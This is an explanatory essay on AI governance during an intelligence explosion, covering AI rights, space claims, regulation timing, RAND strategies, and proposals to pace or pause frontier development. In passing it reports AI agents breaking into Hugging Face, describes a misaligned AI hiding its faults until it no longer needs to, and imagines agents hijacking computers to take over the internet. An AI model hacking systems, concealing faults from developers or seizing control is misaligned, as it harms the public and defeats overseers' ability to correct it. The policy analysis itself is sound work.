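Wide access to AI makes it harder for one group to dominate, but gives more people a chance to misuse it. A single, heavily guarded project would reduce the pressure to race and might be easier to secure, but its leaders could gain enormous power. One compromise is to keep the model's weights secure while letting many people use it, with limits on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons design. Legislators, courts and opposition parties could then get advice as good as the government's. Their access would still depend on whoever controlled the computers, so they would need a legal right to it.

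### How should people treat AI that may have interests?

If some AI systems can suffer or have other interests that matter morally, people could mistreat them in enormous numbers, but giving AI systems rights when none have such interests could reduce human control for no benefit. AI systems' statements about themselves are weak evidence either way, since their owners may train them to deny having feelings, and companies that sell AI companions have a reason to make them seem emotional.

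Human rights don't apply neatly to beings that can be copied. If every running copy of an AI had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would win elections. A person could also delete an AI and later restore it from a saved file with its memories intact, so it isn't clear what would count as killing it.

Giving AI rights could make an AI takeover less or more likely. An AI that can own property and make contracts has less reason to get what it wants by deception. But if it tries to seize power anyway, it starts with more resources. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse don't recommend giving AI as many rights as possible. They suggest minimum standards for AI that may be conscious, such as being able to express its interests honestly, refuse some tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. They think the most important work for now is research on which rights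 would be desirable.

Companies can take some cautious steps without settling whether AI is conscious. For example, keeping a retired model's weights costs little and lets people restore the model later. The decision on whether to give AI the vote can wait longer. Granting it would be much harder to undo, since the new voters could oppose any attempt to take it away.

### Who may claim resources in space?

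AI and robots could make space valuable quickly, even though it looks like a problem for the distant future. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Between the mid-1500s and 1900, Russia used better weapons to expand its territory about 50-fold, and it still benefits from that land. A country or company that reached the Solar System's resources first could also turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance, possibly without attacking anyone.

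Claims beyond the Solar System could last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could reach about ten billion galaxies. The minimum energy needed to accelerate a one-kilogram probe for each galaxy to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so the first to arrive might be able to keep it permanently.

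As of 2025, countries were expected to make major new agreements about space by around 2027. Rules about mining asteroids could become precedents for much larger claims, and relatively few experts work on the subject, so a small number of people might be able to influence the rules. Countries could agree on limits that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Governments may accept such limits more readily while the limits don't yet constrain them. But a country with a large technological lead could ignore the agreements, so space law is probably less urgent than deciding who will control the AI that gives a country that lead.

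### The danger of early rules

People who make rules early know less about what they are regulating. Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report reviews AGI forecasts, describe several drawbacks of early rules. Large companies can afford legal paperwork more easily than small ones, so rules may protect the companies that already lead. Restrictions on openly available models could concentrate power further. Badly written rules could stop people from using AI for defence. Rules could also keep researchers from pursuing some inventions, and governments easily overlook these losses because nobody can count them. And if a small chance of catastrophe justifies any precaution, there is no obvious limit to regulation.

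Legislators can reduce the danger by making rules expire unless they renew them. Suppose a new rule has a 60% chance of doing 10 points of good each year and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm. Its expected benefit is 2 points a year, or 40 points over 20 years. If legislators review it after three years and drop it if it is harmful, the total becomes:

(3 × 2) + (17 × 0.6 × 10) = 108

The review makes the rule more than twice as valuable. But the calculation assumes that legislators will recognise a harmful rule and still be able to drop it. That assumption is reasonable for a rule about company reports, but much less safe for a rule about who commands an army of robots, because the commander could prevent the review.

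Early rules also differ in how many choices they leave for later. A temporary ban on settling other stars would keep almost every option open, while dividing the stars among today's countries would close most of them. Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may consider, and that leaders should weigh their own citizens' interests against other people's only within those limits. By that standard, an advantage over rivals couldn't justify a serious risk of extinction.

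Governments could also agree now to act if a particular warning sign appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Otherwise each advance might look too small to justify a response. Sarma and colleagues would reconsider plans at nearly the same figure, or when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027.

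Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and many difficult tests without much change in policy, and people argue about what each result means. A sensible middle course would be to require the legislature to meet and vote when AI reached the agreed point, but let it choose any response, including doing nothing.

### How uncertain dates change priorities

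People with limited time have to decide how much of it to spend on the possibility that superintelligence comes soon. One way is to multiply the probability of each timeline (say, a 20% chance of superintelligence within two years) by how useful their effort would be if that timeline were right.

| Effort aimed at | Chance of this case | Usefulness in this case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next two years, if such effort is five times as useful | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
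| The next two years, if such effort is twice as useful | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Later dates | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |

For someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance, preparing for it is the better choice if that effort is more than four times as useful as preparing for later arrival (0.8 ÷ 0.2). At a 50% chance, any advantage in usefulness is enough. At 10%, the effort would have to be more than nine times as useful.

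Effort aimed at the next two years may be especially useful because few people are working on plans that could succeed so quickly. But there is also less time to finish the work. If superintelligence arrived in two years, a five-year research programme would finish too late to help.

Some people should still work on the lower-scoring case, because the best opportunities in each case are taken first. If the value of work in each case grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, the best division puts about 61% of people on early arrival in the example where it scores 1.0, and 20% where it scores 0.4. Work that is useful in both cases can score higher than either specialised plan. A measure that is three times as useful as the baseline when superintelligence comes early, and 0.8 times as useful when it comes late, scores (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.24.

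The possibility that superintelligence arrives within two years favours doing urgent work first. If it doesn't arrive by then, people can turn to preparing for a later arrival, but they can't prepare for an early one after it has happened. The argument for delay is weaker for work that must start well in advance, such as training experts or building new institutions.

### Jurkovic's 6 to 12 months

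On 13 November 2026, Jurkovic advised people to aim for results within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thought that AI would probably automate and accelerate much AI research in 2027, and that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, a pause or drastic slowdown before then may often be the only way to avoid catastrophe.

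Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that would take too long, and that they should instead try to persuade AI companies directly or lobby California's government. Jurkovic would lobby the federal government only after an incident about ten times as serious as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jurkovic wants technical researchers outside the companies to measure AI progress, automation and the use of compute, and to investigate misaligned behaviour and hidden abilities. Company employees would give them access and time. Jurkovic would still keep some people working on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence does come soon.

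Some of the routes this advice recommends may be too slow for the deadlines it takes seriously. A law that California passes in its ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, after Jurkovic's 12 months are over. Acting sooner would require a two-thirds vote for an urgent law or an order from the governor. Direct pressure on companies could work faster, because companies can change their own plans without anyone's permission.

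Jurkovic's AGI forecast has also changed a lot. In December 2024, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic expected AGI in 2027. By February 2026, Jurkovic had moved the median to the end of 2029 and admitted that the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In a later edit to the piece, Jurkovic cited METR's report on Anthropic as the main reason for changing the forecast again. Someone who had planned only for 2027, then only for 2029, would have had to change plans twice in two years.

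### Plans for early and late arrival

Mowshowitz's standard is that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027, and plans that meet it could still work after such changes. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he thinks people need more time.

His standard would be too strict if applied to each project separately. A university course on AI law can't help by 2027, and an emergency plan for next summer may be useless by 2035, but a government could sensibly pay for both. The standard works better when applied to all of a government's or movement's projects together. If they would all finish after 2030, or all be pointless after 2027, the government or movement should change some of them.

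Jurkovic and Mowshowitz disagree less than their advice suggests. Both take seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or soon afterwards, and both want more time. But Jurkovic advises most people to concentrate on the next year, while Mowshowitz warns against having nothing left to do if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then. A movement could follow both by putting most of its current effort into urgent work while keeping enough people on longer projects.

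### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

RAND, which advises the US government on security, published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* in 2026. It recommends "Freedom of Action", a strategy under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 473* that the aim is to secure an American advantage while ensuring humanity survives "with agency", meaning people can still make their own choices.

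The strategy has four parts. The government would fund AI safety and prepare society for disruption, develop ways to monitor advanced AI and verify agreements about it, modernise its security agencies, and help citizens and companies respond to emergencies. RAND considers these measures useful because nobody yet knows which of seven more specific strategies will turn out to be right.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
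|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and hold back others | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | People can live safely with AI, and rivals can cooperate |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally on testing, gradual releases and recovery from accidents | People can live safely with AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above agreed limits, with verification | Countries can agree to restrain AI |
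| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign projects | A country can suppress its rivals' AI |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements that could survive attacks by AI | Prevention has failed, and people can't live safely with AI |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Serious danger is far off, or holding AI back is more dangerous |

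Other RAND researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies to find "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking under any of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes trying to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Governments often lose the chance to follow a fixed plan. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives the example of President George W. Bush, who, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, had meant to reduce American commitments abroad.

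Preparing for one strategy can undermine another, which makes it hard to keep every option open. If the United States builds weapons for destroying Chinese data centres, China may be less willing to join a shared project. Tools for verifying what happens in a data centre don't have this problem, since both a moratorium and a joint project would need them. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore start with tools that several strategies need.

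Options can also expire before anyone can use them. If China and the United States need three years to set up a joint project and superintelligence is two years away, money spent on keeping that option open is wasted. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They therefore recommend starting immediately and giving priority to whatever governments can do quickly.

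Clark, whose own company is helping to accelerate AI, thinks current American strategy is mostly acceleration, with too little spent on safety. Outside assessments of AI companies would meet Jurkovic's deadline and Mowshowitz's standard, and would fit RAND's strategy. METR assessed Anthropic in only eleven weeks, so governments could have several more reports like it by mid-2027, and the same methods would still be useful if superintelligence took another ten years.

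## Should AI development be slowed to lengthen the period?

Many plans for the transition period need more time than the shortest forecasts allow, so some people want to lengthen the period. They call for pacing, which would limit how fast companies develop the most capable AI, or for a pause, which would halt some or all of that work for a while.

Amodei, who in January 2026 thought a substantial slowdown untenable, called for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

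### What could extra time buy?

Most supporters of a slowdown want the time for alignment research. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

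Kokotajlo expects alignment to take longer. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he explains that a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on noticing and fixing each fault. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could finish in a few years.

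Slowing down to improve security is a more modest aim. Christiano told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back, someone might well steal the AI or the techniques behind it. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect both. A company can pay experts to attack its defences, so it can tell more easily when they are good enough than when it has solved alignment.

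Voters and governments could also use the time. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the American and Soviet staff who planned together during the Second World War while their governments spied on each other. Officials would need more than a few weeks to build such relationships.

### What could cancel the gain?

If only some countries paused AI development, rivals elsewhere could catch up. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the nearest Chinese company might draw level in about six months if the United States paused alone. If China also paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

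The gap may not close that quickly if, as Kokotajlo thinks, Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. For example, if Chinese companies were nine months behind and slowed to half speed once they had nobody to copy, they would need 18 months to catch up.

Companies could also accumulate chips during a pause. If an agreement failed, Kokotajlo warns, they might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If compute keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' figures, a tenfold increase takes about 21 months. With ten times as many chips, a company could run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. In the simplest model, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about five weeks, though adding chips can't speed up some steps. A pause that doesn't limit chips may therefore shorten the most dangerous period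 as well as delay it.

Research might continue in private, too, because a ban on large training runs wouldn't stop people from testing better algorithms on small ones. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after three years a company would need only 1/27 as much compute to get the same result. Its first large model after the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability.

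### Four proposals

| Proposal | What it limits | How long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The pace of AI development and the growth of compute | About ten years | Each country regulates its own companies, and others verify |
| Draft international agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until it is safe to continue, potentially decades | A coalition led by the United States and China |
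| Amodei's proposed law | Unsafe models, and the use of new models to build better ones | Perhaps 60–90 days for each major new model, or longer | The US government |
| Christiano's pause | Progress in algorithms | Until companies can protect their models and secrets | AI companies |

In *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies pause in the mid-2030s when they reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and they can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in data centres large enough for countries to declare, and that monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

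Even with this slowdown, change would feel very fast. The economy would be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37.

To deal with stockpiled chips, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. That would roughly restore the original position, but a government that expected a race would have a strong reason to keep its own data centres. *Plan A* puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

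The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is stricter. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require countries to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so people couldn't train new models on that scale, though they could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

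These limits work together. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, 16 hidden chips would reach the upper limit only after:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Better algorithms would make small training runs more dangerous, so the agreement would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues accepted that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and could create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also said the political will for it did not exist. They wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research. A year later, according to METR, AI was already speeding up that research substantially.

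Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes a law that would let development continue, with rules for companies building the most capable models. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training such a model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors.

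Lifland supports most of this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, requiring them to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers. A regulator can measure compute more easily than it can judge whether a new kind of AI is safe. But a cap would slow careful and careless companies alike, and it would need an exception for safety research, which companies might exploit.

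### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

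Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a one-week postponement would be much shorter than six weeks.

The reason is that pretraining is only one part of AI research. During the delay, Anthropic's staff can keep using their existing models to write code, run experiments and improve algorithms. What the company loses is the extra help that the next model would have given them. Suppose that model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days costs:

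42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The 6% is invented, and Lifland's model is more complicated, but the example shows how a long delay in one input can cause only a short delay in the result. Chips reserved for pretraining can run experiments in the meantime, and the delayed model can use whatever the researchers discover. But if the delayed model were the first dangerous one, Anthropic would have postponed that danger by much closer to the full six weeks.

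A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so the next one arrives later too, and the delays add up.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
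| A 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |

Lifland calls the last estimate generous because it applies the wait to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by releasing many slightly better models to its own researchers, so the regulator would have to add up small gains.

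*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He compares it with one American company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months, while Lifland compares it with the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Both can be right, since six weeks can be much of a company's lead without giving the world much extra time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem worried about the lead.

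The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to prevent a theft or fix a serious fault, but they are too short for a legislature to pass a law.

### Would a pause now come too early?

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument in his conversation with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, was that if AI companies pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". More capable AI might make the danger clearer to voters and give researchers better models to study.

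In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) makes a related case against companies stopping unilaterally. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that can't be achieved, he wants the companies that take alignment most seriously to stay ahead and then "burn the lead". They would stop just short of superintelligence, use their best AI for alignment research, and release a superintelligence only when a less careful rival was about to overtake them. A company that stopped today would lose the lead this plan requires.

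Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and AI just short of superintelligence would make safety research five times as productive as it is now. Pausing now would give the company six months' worth of research at today's pace, while waiting to pause until it has that AI would give it 30 months' worth. If it had a 50% chance of missing the right moment, waiting would still give it 15 months' worth on average.

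But missing that moment could mean losing control of AI, which is far worse than losing some research. The company would also have to protect its most dangerous model for six months, which Christiano doubts companies could do. An early pause could also last longer than six months if it led to an international agreement. At today's pace, a five-year pause would provide 60 months' worth of research, twice as much as the late pause.

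Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. The choice between an early and a late pause depends heavily on whether pausing early would make an agreement more likely.

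### Can the United States slow down without losing to China?

Amodei opposes a general pause mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But he thinks the United States can still take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills for that purpose, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and he praises the White House for moving to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

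Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help a great deal, slowing down while staying ahead of China could be enough. But the United States would have to use nearly all of its lead, and every American company would have to slow down.

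Export controls could help or hinder a deal with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a treaty. These views are compatible if the United States offers to relax its controls in return for verified limits. If it intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they may protect its lead, but it can't offer to lift them as part of a deal.

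Better security at American companies would reduce the danger from China even without a pause, since winning the race wouldn't protect the United States if China could steal the technology.

### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour, Axios reported in December. In September, Sacks had said that companies were free to slow down by themselves and that liability for harm, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

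Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but doesn't want Amodei or the industry to decide how fast it is developed. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing development, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep companies in their current order.

Sacks made a more specific objection in October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said a bill written by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost about $2.6 million in five years. Legislators could raise the threshold regularly,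 but better algorithms will also make models below it more capable. They could instead base the threshold on a model's capabilities, but those are harder to measure.

Anthropic's stake in the rules is a reason to let someone else write them, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Outside testing and a government veto would also bind Anthropic. Liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

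### The lives lost by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, describes the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He first considers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as:

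(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%

If it added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33% (1 − 40/60).

Few people who want a slowdown would ban superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while it becomes safer. In most of his examples, the best delay is no more than a few years. A long wait adds little if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls anyway, or very slow, because the risk barely falls. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

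Bostrom's model probably overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if a company launches it today. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting a year saves lives only if it cuts that risk below about 18%. At the actual rate, cutting it to just under 19.4% is enough. Waiting would lose even fewer lives if new treatments took years to reach patients.

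His method can even support a long delay. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Suppose that means a 50% chance that everyone dies, and that *Plan A* would lower it to 15%. Even if the delay lasted ten years and 2.5% of people died each year, someone alive today would have about a 66% chance of reaching a safe superintelligence (0.975¹⁰ × 0.85), compared with 50% without the delay. But if the risk today were only 20%, the delay would reduce that person's chance from 80% to 66%.

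### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Lifland would resume development if China refused any deal. The two might give similar advice if they agreed on how long alignment will take and what China will do. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well future AI will treat people, and how much it matters that today's AI mostly seems nice. More alignment research could narrow that disagreement, though friendly behaviour in weak AI may not last in AI that no longer needs human approval.

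Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive now. Someone who also counts people who might live later would wait much longer for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view can justify very long delays. People alive today also have conflicting interests, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for safer AI and a 75-year-old with cancer probably can't.

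People also weigh bad outcomes differently. Someone who thinks rule by a foreign dictator would be almost as bad as extinction will accept more risk of losing control of AI to stay ahead of China than someone who thinks extinction would be far worse.
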